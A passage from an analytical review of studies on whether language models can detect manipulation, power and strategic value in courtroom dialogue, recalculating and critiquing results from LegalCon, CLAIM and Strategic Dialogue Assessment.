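| Always yes | 0.609 | 100% | 100% | 0.50 | | |
| Llama 3.1 8B, zero-shot | 0.609 | 60% | 38% | 0.61 | 0.481 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, few-shot | 0.622 | 81% | 67% | 0.57 | 0.449 | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B, zero-shot | 0.609 | 94% | 90% | 0.52 | 0.340 | 0.13 |
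| Mistral 7B, few-shot | 0.667 | 75% | 46% | 0.64 | 0.481 | 0.31 |
| Mistral 7B, inferred intents only | 0.667 | 67% | 34% | 0.66 | 0.526 | 0.30 |
| CLAIM | 0.731 | 82% | 41% | 0.71 | 0.609 | 0.36 |

With no examples in the prompt, Mistral and Llama were each exactly as accurate as a program that labels every conversation manipulative. Mistral labelled nearly all of them manipulative. Llama used the label more selectively and distinguished manipulative from non-manipulative conversations somewhat, but it missed 38 manipulative ones.

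CLAIM got 114 of the 156 conversations right. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is wide, from about 0.66 to 0.80, but CLAIM very likely does better than always answering yes. The interval for few-shot Mistral is about 0.59 to 0.74, so it may do no better than always answering yes.

It is less certain that CLAIM is better than few-shot Mistral, because CLAIM got only ten more conversations right. Both systems answered the same questions, so the strength of the evidence depends on how often one was right and the other wrong. If that happened on 30 conversations, CLAIM was right on 20 of them and Mistral on 10, and chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. If it happened on fewer, the evidence for CLAIM is stronger.

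Even if the improvement is real, a flag from CLAIM is weak evidence of manipulation. CLAIM flagged manipulative conversations only twice as often as non-manipulative ones, so most of its flags would be wrong where manipulation is rare.

### Naming the manipulator and the techniques

The scores for naming the manipulator also fit a calculation over all 156 conversations rather than only the 95 with manipulation, which suggests that "nobody" counted as correct when there was no manipulation. If so, always answering "nobody" would score 0.39, and zero-shot Mistral scored lower.

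CLAIM's score of 0.609 means 95 correct answers. Up to 36 of these could be conversations it correctly judged free of manipulation, so it named the right person in at least 59 of the 95 manipulative conversations, or 62%. The equivalent figure for few-shot Mistral is 44%. CLAIM's gain in naming the manipulator may therefore be larger than its gain in detecting manipulation, though at 62% it would still miss the manipulator or accuse the wrong person in more than a third of manipulative conversations.

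Sheshanarayana and colleagues measured the overlap between the techniques a model listed and those people listed. They divided the number of techniques on both lists by the number on at least one. If people listed guilt tripping and emotional appeal, and a model listed emotional appeal, evasion and deflection, the overlap would be one out of four, or 0.25. CLAIM's overlap averaged 0.36.

That average seems to overstate how well CLAIM identifies techniques. The correct list of techniques for a non-manipulative conversation is empty, so a model appears to get full marks just by recognising that the conversation isn't manipulative. In both zero-shot tests, the number of perfectly correct lists equals the number of conversations the model correctly judged non-manipulative (38 for Llama and 6 for Mistral), so neither model seems to have got any non-empty list exactly right. If 36 of CLAIM's perfect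 scores also came from empty lists, its average overlap on manipulative conversations was only about 0.2, which is too low to give much weight to an accusation that names a technique.

### What produced the improvement

CLAIM's design assumes that working out intent helps detect manipulation. To test this, the researchers had Mistral judge manipulation from the inferred intents alone. It was right 104 times out of 156, the same score as few-shot Mistral, which had the whole conversation and five solved examples. For this model, the short summaries of intent were therefore about as useful as 1,000 words of dialogue. The summaries may be good, or a small model may make poor use of a long transcript.

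The full system got ten more answers right than the intents-only version, but it was given the conversation along with the summaries, used a model fine-tuned on hundreds of LegalCon conversations, and divided the work among four agents. The researchers didn't test a single fine-tuned model, or four agents without fine-tuning, so we can't tell whether the agents helped.

Fine-tuning is the more likely explanation. It helped a great deal in the studies of shop chatbots and web videos, neither of which used a team of agents. A fair test would be to train one copy of Mistral 7B on the same conversations and ask it the three questions directly.

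### The birthday party

The child-support example that opens the paper shows how hard it is to name one manipulator. One parent says another child, Susie, had a party that cost $2,000, and someone asks whether the parent was trying to keep up. The parent replies that their own party cost less and was reasonable. The other parent tells the judge that they are "more than happy" to help their daughter celebrate, but that there comes a point where it's frivolous.

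ChatGPT-4o labelled the plaintiff as the manipulator and guilt tripping as the technique. Sheshanarayana and colleagues count both labels as wrong. Guilt tripping looks like a poor choice, because nobody in the excerpt is plainly trying to make anyone feel guilty. The choice of the plaintiff is harder to judge.

LegalCon defines "framing the narrative", one of its 11 techniques, as selectively highlighting parts of a story to influence an audience. Almost everyone who speaks in court does that. In this exchange, the plaintiff is probably the parent who gave the party. If so, mentioning Susie's $2,000 party makes a cheaper one sound modest. The other parent shows goodwill before complaining, which presents a refusal to pay as concern about waste. Whoever asked about keeping up with Susie was also framing the story, by suggesting that the motive was envy.

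A reader choosing between them would want to know how much the party cost, what the support order covers and whether the complaining parent had agreed to the party beforehand. If that parent had agreed, calling the party frivolous in front of the judge would be misleading. The excerpt contains none of this information, so GPT-4o's mistake may be due as much to the question as to the model.

### What LegalCon can't test

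Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B are small and old. Sheshanarayana and colleagues ran their experiments on a single consumer graphics card, which ruled out larger models. GPT-4o appears only in the birthday example. Nobody seems to have published a frontier model's scores on LegalCon since, although the researchers released their code and data. The main later use of this work is the belief-change test by Shen and colleagues. They point out that LegalCon does not measure whether anyone's belief changed.

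The mix of sources is a more serious problem. Television courts need conflict, while Supreme Court arguments are usually technical discussions between lawyers and justices. If the labellers found manipulation more often on television, a model could score well by recognising the source, and a fine-tuned model would be especially likely to learn this shortcut. Suppose half the conversations came from each source, and 85% of the television ones and 40% of the Supreme Court ones were manipulative. A model that answered yes for every television conversation and no for every Supreme Court one would be right 72.5% of the time, almost the same as CLAIM. These proportions are invented, but the paper doesn't break down its label counts by source, so readers can't rule out a similar imbalance.

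Neither source has much questioning like that of the landlord's lawyer. Supreme Court arguments have no witnesses, and people on television court programmes mostly represent themselves.

LegalCon also can't show whether a model considers the speaker's role. Each line has a role label, such as "Judge" or "Defendant's Lawyer", but the researchers never changed a role label while keeping the words the same. A model that ignored these labels might get the same scores.

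### Whether models notice who has power

A speaker's role affects their power, among other things. *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether models judge power as people do outside the courtroom. Native speakers labelled who had more power, and what kind, in 100 scenes from French and Egyptian Arabic films. Models then made the same judgements from the dialogue, a summary of the scene and a summary of the story so far. The table uses a measure of agreement that, like kappa, corrects for chance.

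| Question | Language | Two people | Gemini 3.1 Pro and people | GPT-5.1 and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What kind of relationship is it? | French | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.46 |
| | Egyptian Arabic | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Who has more power? | French | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| | Egyptian Arabic | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0.12 |

Gemini recognised relationships nearly as well as people did, but it often disagreed with them about who had more power. A reader can know that two characters are father and son without knowing which of them has more power. People also often disagreed with each other about power, so some of the models' "errors" may be reasonable readings.

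When models and people disagreed about the type of power, the models most often chose legitimate authority where people had chosen coercion or power based on rewards. This kind of mistake matters for courts because a model could treat a judge's threat to a parent who won't settle as an ordinary use of the judge's position. But people also disagreed with each other about this distinction. In a film about an abusive father, one labeller saw paternal authority where another saw domination.

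Speaker labels like "Judge" in a courtroom transcript show who holds formal power, which should make one part of the assessment easier. But they don't show informal power, such as the power a father may have over his former wife.

### Whether an assigned role changes what a model does

Other studies have given models roles and observed their behavior. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, paired characters of unequal status, such as a justice and a lawyer or a head chef and a sous chef. One character tried to persuade the other, and GPT-5 graded whether the attempt succeeded. When GPT-5 also played the characters, higher-status persuaders succeeded 18.2% of the time and lower-status persuaders 15.7%. When the small Qwen 2.5 7B played them, the rates were 30.9% and 25.0%.

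Vijjini and colleagues conclude that larger models are less affected by status. That is plausible, but part of the evidence is weak because they report two different success rates for high-status persuaders played by Llama 3.1 70B, 18.5% in the main results and 22.5% in the appendix. If the higher figure is correct, the status gap is about as wide as for the small Llama model.

They also told the models to show no authority bias. GPT-5's gap almost vanished, but persuasion also fell below 2% whoever was speaking. The instruction seems to have made the characters refuse to be persuaded, rather than weigh arguments without regard to status. Telling a grader to "ignore the speaker's role" could fail in a similar way, for instance by making it call everything manipulative, or nothing.

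These conversations can't show why the higher-status character did better, because the models wrote new dialogue each time. A "justice" may have argued more forcefully than a "lawyer", or the listener may have deferred to the title.

An experiment with much less talk isolates deference better. In Barkett (2026), *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, two copies of GPT-4.1 nano rated film reviews, saw each other's ratings and could revise their own. The copy introduced as a "junior trainee" moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy introduced as the "senior expert and team leader". Since the copies were identical, the introductions must have caused the difference. But when a weaker model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, had the senior title, both models deferred about 75% of the time and the title made no clear difference.

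Labels matter even less in some other settings. *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026) tested how readily six models gave up correct answers under pressure. Much of the effect remained when the wrong answer had no source. Attributing it to experts added about 13 percentage points, but most other kinds of speaker added little or nothing. The increase from citing experts fell to about two points when the models couldn't see a list of possible answers.

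In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), models shared a limited resource in a game where one player moved last and could take as much as it liked. Replacing "king" and "peasant" with neutral names made no meaningful difference, because the players were responding to what the rules let them do. GPT-4o mini still took 98% as the leader and exhausted the resource within about a round, while GPT-4o took 30% and kept the game going.

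All these models were acting in a situation, whereas a grader reads about one, so a model that defers to a "senior expert" won't necessarily excuse a judge in a transcript. But the studies show that a title and the power behind it can have separate effects, so a test of graders should vary them separately.

### A role-swap experiment

Research on domestic abuse provides a good template. In *Gender Disparities in LLM-Based Intimate Partner Violence Detection*, Prama, Fudolig and colleagues (2026) took 475 posts from a relationship-advice forum and rewrote each in four versions that differed only in the sexes of the victim and the perpetrator. Four models answered the same questions about all 1,900 versions. Llama 4 labelled the perpetrator as intending to exert power and control in 32% of the posts when a man had mistreated a woman, but in 22% when a woman had mistreated a man. The behaviour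 described was the same, so the model's judgment of intent depended on the sexes of the people involved.

The published rates for Gemini 3 are identical for two men and two women on all ten questions, which looks like a copying error. Prama and colleagues had no correct answers to check the models' answers against, so they can show that a model is inconsistent but not which of its answers is right.

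A courtroom version could start with 200 short exchanges containing a line that several people might plausibly say, such as "You want what is best for your child, don't you?" Each exchange would appear with and without a title, and with and without a note about the speaker's power:

| Version | Speaker's label | Note above the exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Speaker A | None |
| Title only | Judge | None |
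| Power only | Speaker A | Speaker A will decide where the child lives. |
| Title and power | Judge | The judge will decide where the child lives. |

A matching set would make the speaker the father's lawyer and include a note that the speaker represents him and can't decide the case. The words of the exchange would stay the same throughout.

Some swaps wouldn't make sense. A judge doesn't call a witness "Your Honor", and changing who is suing whom can alter the meaning of every other line. *Language Models Show a "Women-Are-Wonderful" Effect in Blame Attribution* (2026) uses a model to swap the sexes of people in stories about personal disputes, with a useful instruction to reject any swap that makes the story contradictory or ruins its central conflict.

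The model would receive each version in a new session and answer separately whether the speaker is manipulating someone and whether the rules permit the line. Each version should be run several times, because models can give different answers to identical text, and that variation could be mistaken for an effect of the role.

The analysis could follow Prama and colleagues, who used a regression that gives each post its own starting point:

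log odds of "manipulative" = baseline + title + power + title and power together + this exchange

The last term accounts for some exchanges sounding more manipulative than others, whoever is speaking. The other terms measure how much the title and the note change the answer. Because each exchange is compared with itself, the experiment doesn't have to be huge. Suppose the model gave different answers for the judge and the lawyer in 40 of the 200 exchanges, and called the judge's line manipulative in 28 of those. If the title had no effect, a split at least that uneven would occur about 2% of the time.

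Swapping the sexes in an exchange usually shouldn't change a grader's answers, but changing the roles should change them somewhat, because a judge's question can put pressure on a mother that the father's lawyer's question can't. So the experiment also needs people who know courtrooms to label the versions, with each person seeing only one version of an exchange. If their answers change when the speaker can decide the case, a good grader's answers should change in the same direction and by a similar amount. A grader whose answers change with the word "Judge", but not with the note about who decides the case, is probably relying on what it associates with judges rather than on the pressure on the mother.

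## Whether models see what an answer does for a witness under cross-examination

A grader of courtroom talk has to follow what the speakers are trying to achieve and who has power over whom. LegalCon can't test this closely because its labels apply to whole conversations. Cross-examination allows a finer test, since each answer a witness gives leaves their side a little better or worse off. An utterance's strategic value is how far it advances or harms the speaker's own goal. It differs from manipulation, but a model that can't tell when an admission has hurt a witness will struggle to work out what the lawyer was trying to achieve.

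### When listeners can't assume cooperation

Zheng and colleagues give the example of a flight attendant under cross-examination. A lawyer asks whether she ever falsified incident reports about in-flight safety. She replies that, to her knowledge, a colleague once "corrected" one.

Most people would take this as a denial, though she hasn't actually denied anything. Paul Grice, a philosopher of language, explained in 1975 how listeners arrive at such meanings. He assumed that people in a conversation normally cooperate and so observe four maxims: say what you believe to be true (quality), give the right amount of information (quantity), be relevant (relevance) and be clear (manner). A listener who assumes that the flight attendant is cooperating can reason as follows:

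1. The lawyer asked about her conduct, and she talked about a colleague's.
2. She is trying to answer the question, so the colleague must be relevant to it.
3. The colleague would be relevant if that was the only such case she knew of.
4. So she is telling the lawyer that she never falsified a report.

An implicature is a meaning that a speaker conveys by saying something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* lists "misleading without lying" among the purposes of implicature.

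The second step fails in court. The flight attendant and the lawyer want opposite things, so he has no reason to assume that she is trying to answer his question. She may have falsified reports herself and answered with a true sentence about someone else. For this reason, Asher and Lascarides argue in *Strategic conversation* (2013) that models of conversation based on strong cooperation don't apply to cross-examination or political debate.

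The maxims still matter in court, because a witness who gives clear and relevant answers seems more credible. A witness may therefore follow them for selfish reasons. The flight attendant's answer also helps her, at least for the moment, because it suggests a denial to the jurors without giving the lawyer a statement he can prove false.

When Zheng and colleagues asked GPT-4o about this exchange, it called her response uncooperative and detrimental, because an evasive answer raises suspicion. They count "detrimental" as a mistake, but it is a less obvious one than they suggest, because their prompt asked whether the response increased her risk of losing without saying compared with what. Her answer is probably worse for her than a flat "no" and better than a "yes".

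Samuel Bronston, a film producer, was testifying under oath when a lawyer asked whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had, and Bronston replied, "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich." That was true, but it implied that he had never had a personal account in Switzerland, and he had had one for years. In a unanimous 1973 opinion by Chief Justice Burger, the Supreme Court held that an answer that is literally true but "arguably misleading by negative implication" could not be perjury. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains that the Court made the lawyer responsible for noticing an evasion and bringing the witness back to the question. A lawyer who assumes that an evasive witness is being cooperative in Grice's sense may therefore miss the need to ask again.

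### Message Exchange Games

Bronston had nothing to gain by informing the lawyer who was questioning him. In *Message Exchange Games in Strategic Contexts*, Asher, Paul and Venant (2016) developed a theory for conversations like this one, in which the speakers are trying to impress somebody else. Two players take turns making commitments, and a third party called the Jury scores each turn. The Jury can represent a courtroom jury, the voters watching a debate or even one of the players. It is unbiased in most of the theory, but *Bias in Semantic and Discourse Interpretation* (2018) describes a version in which it has beliefs and biases.

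A commitment is something a speaker can be held to after stating or implying it, whatever the speaker believes. In a malpractice case that Asher and colleagues use as an example, a lawyer asked a witness to confirm that a surgeon "tore apart" a nerve, and the witness said, "Correct." A moment later he tried to change this to a "division" of the nerve. The lawyer pointed out that the witness seemed to have taken a hint from his own side's lawyer, and asked if he wanted to retract his answer. The witness's view of the operation probably didn't change, but by agreeing to a loaded phrase he had given the lawyer something to attack.

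The theory needs a third party because, in the standard economic model of signalling, two people with completely opposed interests tell each other nothing. Neither has any reason to believe the other. The Jury gives a witness a reason to answer, because refusing might look like an admission. The theory also assumes that conversations have no final turn. If a witness knew which question would be the last, he could refuse to answer it without suffering for it later. The lawyer would foresee this and not bother to ask it, so the question before it would become the last, and so on back to the beginning. Real cross-examinations do end, but a witness rarely knows which question will be the last.

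The Jury's score for a turn is:

score = (coherence + responsiveness) × consistency × credibility × winning potential

| Term | Values | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Coherence | 1 or −1 | Whether the turn connects to anything said earlier |
| Responsiveness | 1 or −1 | Whether it connects to the other player's last turn |
| Consistency | 1 or 0 | Whether the speaker has avoided self-contradiction so far |
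| Credibility | 0 to 1 | How far the Jury trusts the speaker |
| Winning potential | 1 or 0 | Whether the speaker can still achieve their goal |

Credibility starts at 1, and each successful attack by the other player multiplies it by a number below 1. Once consistency falls to 0, it stays there, and the speaker scores nothing for the rest of the conversation. To win, a player must keep their average score above 0.5 in the long run.

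Asher and colleagues assume that Bronston wanted to avoid committing himself either way about a personal account. His reply about the company was coherent, responsive and consistent, and it still allowed him to achieve that goal. With full credibility, he would score (1 + 1) × 1 × 1 × 1 = 2. If he had returned to an earlier topic instead, his reply would have been coherent but unresponsive, and the sum in brackets would have been 0. A truthful "yes" or a false "no" would also have scored 0, because either would have committed him. The "no" would also have left him without a defence if the lawyer had then produced bank records, whereas after his actual answer he could still claim that he had been talking only about the company.

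But the prosecution may have more than one way to win. In *Games in linguistics*, Asher, Hunter and Paul describe a prosecutor who wants either to get a commitment from the witness or to show the jury that the witness is evading. Bronston's reply is much riskier if the prosecutor has the second goal.

Few researchers have tried to apply this scoring to real dialogue, though *Evaluating Conversational Success* tried a weighted version on part of a political debate. Two of the terms are hard to measure. Nobody can observe credibility directly, and an assessor could only know whether a witness can still win by knowing every way the conversation might continue. The formula is also too coarse for cross-examination. In the 1994 West Memphis Three trials, the defence called Richard Ofshe, an expert on police coercion, to testify that officers had coerced a defendant's statement. The prosecutor asked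 whether Ofshe had heard officers yelling on the tapes, and he said he had not. He later said that the officers' questions had directly specified what the answers should be. Both replies are coherent, responsive, consistent and apparently honest, so both would score 2, even though the first helped the prosecutor and the second helped the defence.

### Four kinds of answer

Strategic Dialogue Assessment, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed, makes that distinction. It starts by asking what the witness's answer commits them to, in relation to the question, and puts the answer into one of four types:

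- **Beneficial (1):** it strengthens the witness's side.
- **Neutral (0.5):** it answers the question without clearly helping either side, as when a witness gives their name.
- **None (−0.5):** it doesn't answer the question, even by implication.
- **Detrimental (−1):** it supports the questioner's side.

The same words can affect a witness differently depending on the question and the lawyer's aim. For example, "Yes, sir" is detrimental if the lawyer is trying to cast doubt on the witness's mental state and asks whether the witness is taking medication.

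The method replaces the Jury's trust in the speaker with something easier to label, which is whether the answer violates a maxim. A violation of relevance or manner has a weight of 0.4, and a violation of quality 0.2. (Quantity is part of quality in this scheme.) If *v* is the total weight of an answer's violations, its scores are:

| Type of answer | Benefit | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Beneficial | 1 | *v* |
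| Neutral | 0.5 | 0.5 × *v* |
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| Detrimental | *v* | 1 |

A vague or indirect answer therefore helps the witness less if it is beneficial and does less damage if it is detrimental, because a vague admission is less useful to the other side than a plain one. If the answer contradicts something the witness said earlier, the penalty also rises by 0.2 times all the benefit the witness has accumulated. Unlike in Message Exchange Games, a contradiction doesn't automatically make the witness lose.

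The third score is cumulative. It is the running total of benefits minus the running total of penalties, after each total is converted to a z-score (its distance from its own average, in standard deviations).

A summary on Zheng and colleagues' project page describes the method as commitment multiplied by credibility and consistency. The actual formulas are more complicated, and working through the paper's main example turns up some errors. The example has four of Ofshe's answers. In the first, he says that the officers' questions specified the answers. Asked whether officers' statements showed that they had given the suspect a key detail of the crime, he replies, "Perhaps there is no such record." He then corrects the prosecutor about how long an interview lasted. Finally, asked which coercive tactics he alleges, he says that he must first break the interrogation down into parts.

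| Ofshe's answer | Type | *v* | Benefit | Penalty | Running totals | Cumulative score, recalculated | Cumulative score, published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions specified the answers | Beneficial | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | 0.12 | 1.34 |
| "Perhaps there is no such record" | Detrimental | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1.4 and 1 | −0.44 | 1.12 |
| Corrects the interview's length | Neutral | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 and 1.2 | 0.56 | −1.92 |
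| Must first break it down | None | 0.8 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.9 and 1.7 | −0.25 | −0.61 |

The first error is a wrong sign in the formula for benefit. As printed, the formula multiplies a detrimental answer's value of −1 by its violations, which would give Ofshe's second answer a benefit of −0.4. Hedging would then make an admission worse, the opposite of what the paper argues. The appendix uses +0.4, which must be the intended value.

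The other errors are in the appendix itself. For the second answer, the running benefit is 1.4, the four running benefits average 1.55, and their standard deviation is 0.38, so the z-score is −0.40. Subtracting the penalty's z-score of 0.04 gives a cumulative score of −0.44. Zheng and colleagues get 1.12 because they swap the benefit and penalty totals and divide by the variances instead of the standard deviations. In their published scores, Ofshe's position drops sharply when he makes a harmless correction and recovers when he fails to answer. The recalculated scores fall after the admission and the non-answer and rise after the correction, as one would expect.

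These mistakes may be confined to the example. If the same swap affected the main results, it would reverse the cumulative scores for both people and models, so the correlation between them would stay the same. Even when calculated correctly, the cumulative score is hard to interpret. It compares each running total with the average running total over the whole excerpt. Ofshe's best answer gets only 0.12 because he gained more benefit later, which raised that average.

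### The trials and the people who labelled them

The Crooked Path Dataset, which Zheng and colleagues built to try out the method, contains cross-examinations from the West Memphis Three trials, the O.J. Simpson trial (1995) and the Enron trial of Kenneth Lay and Jeffrey Skilling (2006). Of its 3,325 question-and-answer pairs, 2,025 come from the Simpson trial, 1,226 from West Memphis and only 74 from Enron.

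Three annotators, a journalist and two linguistics students, labelled around 800 turns. They took a juror's perspective and saw each exchange with the witness's role, a summary of the earlier testimony and up to ten recent exchanges. All three labelled one complete cross-examination of about 150 turns. They agreed fairly well on the type of commitment, with a kappa of 0.59, and their benefit and penalty scores correlated at 0.65 and 0.66. They then labelled separate cases, so most answers have only one annotator's label.

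The written instructions also mix up "none" and "neutral", which the formulas treat differently. In one example, someone asked about a Swiss bank account replies that he has worked for his company for ten years. The instructions explain that this reply doesn't commit him to any answer, which is the definition of "none", but they give the reply the number for "neutral". An annotator who followed the example would give 0.5 to an answer that should get −0.5.

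Zheng and colleagues compared cross-examination with direct examination by the witness's own side to see whether the scores reflect opposed goals. Detrimental commitments and maxim violations were rare in direct examination and more common in cross-examination, although even there most answers followed the maxims. The result, which Zheng and colleagues call illustrative, is plausible, but all the direct examination came from one witness, so it may reflect that person's manner or preparation.

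The annotators also judged which side was winning after each answer. They often disagreed, with a kappa of 0.29. But an annotator's own benefit and penalty labels predicted that annotator's choice 74.6% of the time, with an AUROC of 0.80. The best model, asked directly who was winning, reached an AUROC of 0.68. The comparison favours the labels, because the same person gave both the labels and the verdict in the same sitting. Someone who has just marked an answer as undermining the witness will naturally say that the questioner is ahead. The result shows that each annotator's judgments are consistent with one another, but it can't show that the scores would predict what a real jury decides.

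### How far models agreed with people

Zheng and colleagues tested small and medium-sized models from OpenAI, Google, Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model read the transcript up to a given answer and labelled it for commitment, maxim violations and consistency. The models' average results look very poor compared with the human ones. For commitment type, the average kappa was 0.14 for the models and 0.59 between people.

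That comparison is a little unfair because the human figures come from the one witness all three annotators labelled, while the models' averages cover all the trials. The third and fourth columns below use the published results for that witness, and the third is an average calculated from them. The figures for benefit, penalty and the cumulative score are correlations, where 1 means two labellers rank the answers in the same order. The other figures are versions of kappa.

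| Measure | People with each other | All models, all trials | All models, same witness | Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, same witness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment type | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.41 |
| Benefit | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| Penalty | 0.66 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Cumulative score | 0.83 | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| Relevance violations | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Manner violations | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
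| Quality violations | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |

Using the same witness changes the averages for commitment, benefit and penalty only slightly, so the typical model was still far behind. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google designed to be fast and cheap, had the strongest result on these three measures for this witness, getting about two-thirds of the way to human agreement.

The correlations between cumulative scores are too unstable to mean much. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model's scores had a correlation of 0.97 with people's for one Enron witness and −0.69 for the other. Running totals drift over time, so two that drift in the same direction will correlate strongly even if the labels behind them rarely match.

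### Did models really spot the maxim violations?

Zheng and colleagues conclude that models are good at recognising violations of the maxims, but add that violations are rare, which inflates the scores. The version of kappa they use assumes each label is equally likely by chance. If 3.5% of answers are dishonest and a model calls every answer honest, it agrees with people 96.5% of the time and gets a kappa of (0.965 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.93.

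On the shared witness, every model scored exactly 0.93 for quality, including those that labelled commitments no better than chance. Across all the trials, larger and smaller models tied on quality in 23 of 24 comparisons. The published prompt may explain these scores. It describes a four-point scale from honesty to dishonesty, on which only a 3 or a 4 counts as a violation, but then instructs the model to report truthfulness as 0 or 1. A model that followed the second instruction could never report a violation. The scores therefore provide little evidence that models can tell when a witness is being dishonest.

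Relevance and manner are better tests because the models' scores on them varied. The models were close to people on relevance, but they matched people on manner only when the average included easier testimony from the other trials.

On average, the annotators caught only 25% of the contradictions, and most of the models caught none. Contradictions were too rare in these trials to support a firm conclusion, but they are the kind of evidence that could expose a lie without anyone having to infer what the witness was thinking.

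### Size and reasoning

Larger models did better than smaller ones. On average, their benefit correlations were 0.16 higher and their penalty correlations 0.12 higher, and they did better on commitment type in 21 of 24 comparisons. Extra instructions and examples made little difference. When Zheng and colleagues reminded two of the models that a strategic witness doesn't share the questioner's goals, or separately gave them solved examples, the averages changed by less than 0.1.

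Models that reason at length before answering did worse on average than models that don't, most clearly on penalties, where correlations were 0.10 lower. But most of these comparisons are between two models that were trained differently. The three DeepSeek models, for instance, are versions of Llama and Qwen with further training on reasoning written by a larger model, and that training may have damaged other abilities. The best comparison is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Zheng and colleagues ran with reasoning switched on and off. Averaged over the six sets of cross-examinations in the published results, its penalty correlation fell by only 0.02 with reasoning on, compared with 0.10 to 0.14 for the DeepSeek models. Its benefit correlation rose by 0.05. Reasoning therefore seems to have done little for this task, and the evidence that it does harm is weak.

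The models' written reasoning contains some revealing mistakes, although it may not reflect how they reached their answers. Asked about being refused as an expert, Ofshe admitted that a judge had once rejected a related line of testimony. One model first labeled this answer detrimental, which matches the researchers' reading. It then wrote that he was giving context and limiting the damage, switched labels several times, and settled on beneficial, treating his attempt to limit the damage as a gain.

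Another model made the opposite mistake. A witness said that an interview had lasted three hours, more or less, and had produced an 87-page transcript. Zheng and colleagues count this answer as beneficial because it shows that the witness spent a lot of time with the defendant. The model took the hedging as uncertainty and called the answer detrimental. In both cases the model seems to have been swayed by the manner of the answer and overlooked what it admitted or established. GPT-4o's view of the flight attendant could be another example of this.

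Some of the models' errors, and so some of the gap between models and people, may come from the prompt. The annotators saw the witness's role beside each exchange, but the published prompt has no place for it. A model could often work out from the transcript who had called the witness, but a small model given a long transcript might not.

### What strategic value can't show

The method measures how much an answer helps or hurts the witness's side, and honesty counts only insofar as it affects that. A high score therefore doesn't mean that the witness is manipulating anyone. A witness who denies a charge clearly and truthfully gets a benefit of 1 and no penalty. One who lies just as clearly gets the same score if the annotator doesn't notice. If the annotator thinks the witness is lying, the penalty is only 0.2, which leaves a score of 0.8. An honest, straightforward admission scores −1.

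The method also scores only the witness's answers, although accusations of manipulation in cross-examination are often about the lawyer. In the deposit hearing, the tenant's reply about her baby in hospital would probably count as no commitment, with a penalty of 0.5. Her final reply, that she supposes she can't be sure about the walls, would count as detrimental. The scores would show that the landlord's lawyer had gained something from the exchange, but they would be the same whether he had exposed a poor memory or shamed her into giving up an accurate one.

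Scoring each answer separately can miss a trap laid over several questions, like the one for the mother in the custody hearing. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that their scores leave out such delayed effects. The scores can also undervalue patience. At the Enron trial, a defence lawyer put a long accusation to Andrew Fastow, the company's former finance chief, and asked if that was what he was suggesting. Fastow replied, "Are you asking me?" This reply counts as no commitment and is penalized, though it may have given him time to think or forced the lawyer to ask a clearer question.

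The numbers are partly arbitrary, as Zheng and colleagues say. An admission that could convict a defendant gets the same −1 as a minor embarrassment. The weights also imply some debatable rankings. For example, an admission that is both vague and indirect has a net score of −0.2, which is better for the witness than the −0.5 for not answering. The main results are correlations, so only the order of the scores matters, but different weights could change that order. The results for commitment type don't depend on the weights, so they are the safest to rely on.

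Neither the annotators nor the researchers were lawyers, although the researchers consulted a legal expert. A trial lawyer might see value in an answer that a lay reader marks as a loss. An expert witness who readily concedes a small point can seem more trustworthy on the large ones, and Zheng and colleagues note that Ofshe's admission about the rejected testimony could be read this way. But jurors aren't lawyers either, so lay annotators may be a reasonable guide to how an answer would strike a jury.

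All the models date from 2025 or earlier, and most were small for their time. Zheng and colleagues' poster for SIGDIAL 2026, a conference on dialogue research, repeats the findings without adding newer models. Larger models did better, and the best result came from a cheap one, so today's strongest models may well do much better than these averages.

A rerun would be more informative if it changed one thing at a time, as Zheng and colleagues suggest for future work. The witness's side is an obvious choice. "Perhaps there is no such record" hurt Ofshe because he was testifying that the police had coerced the suspect. If a police officer had given the same answer to a defence lawyer, it would have helped the prosecution. A model that follows the speakers' goals should reverse its label when the witness changes sides, while a model reacting to the word "perhaps" would not.

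## How far people agree on what is manipulative

In most manipulation datasets, nobody knew what the speakers intended, so a label of "manipulative" can be correct only in the weaker sense that most careful readers with the same text and definition would choose it. Agreement between labellers is good evidence that a label is correct in this sense, but weaker evidence about the speaker. Ten readers of the deposit hearing might all conclude that the landlord's lawyer was manipulating the tenant. But if the lawyer sincerely believed that tiredness had spoiled her memory, they would all be wrong on accounts of manipulation that depend on the speaker's beliefs.

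### Agreement in the main datasets

Three students labelled each film dialogue in MentalManip, and Wang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.596 for whether it contained manipulation. The sizes of their test sets reveal how the votes fell:

| Students who said yes | Dialogues | Consensus label | Majority label | Share of yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2,016 | Manipulative | Manipulative | 1 |
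| 2 | 802 | Dropped | Manipulative | 0.67 |
| 1 | 283 | Dropped | Not manipulative | 0.33 |
| 0 | 899 | Not manipulative | Not manipulative | 0 |

On average, two students who read the same dialogue gave the same answer 82% of the time. About two-thirds of all the answers were yes, so chance alone would produce 55% agreement. Agreement above chance was therefore (0.82 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.55), or 0.60 of the maximum possible.

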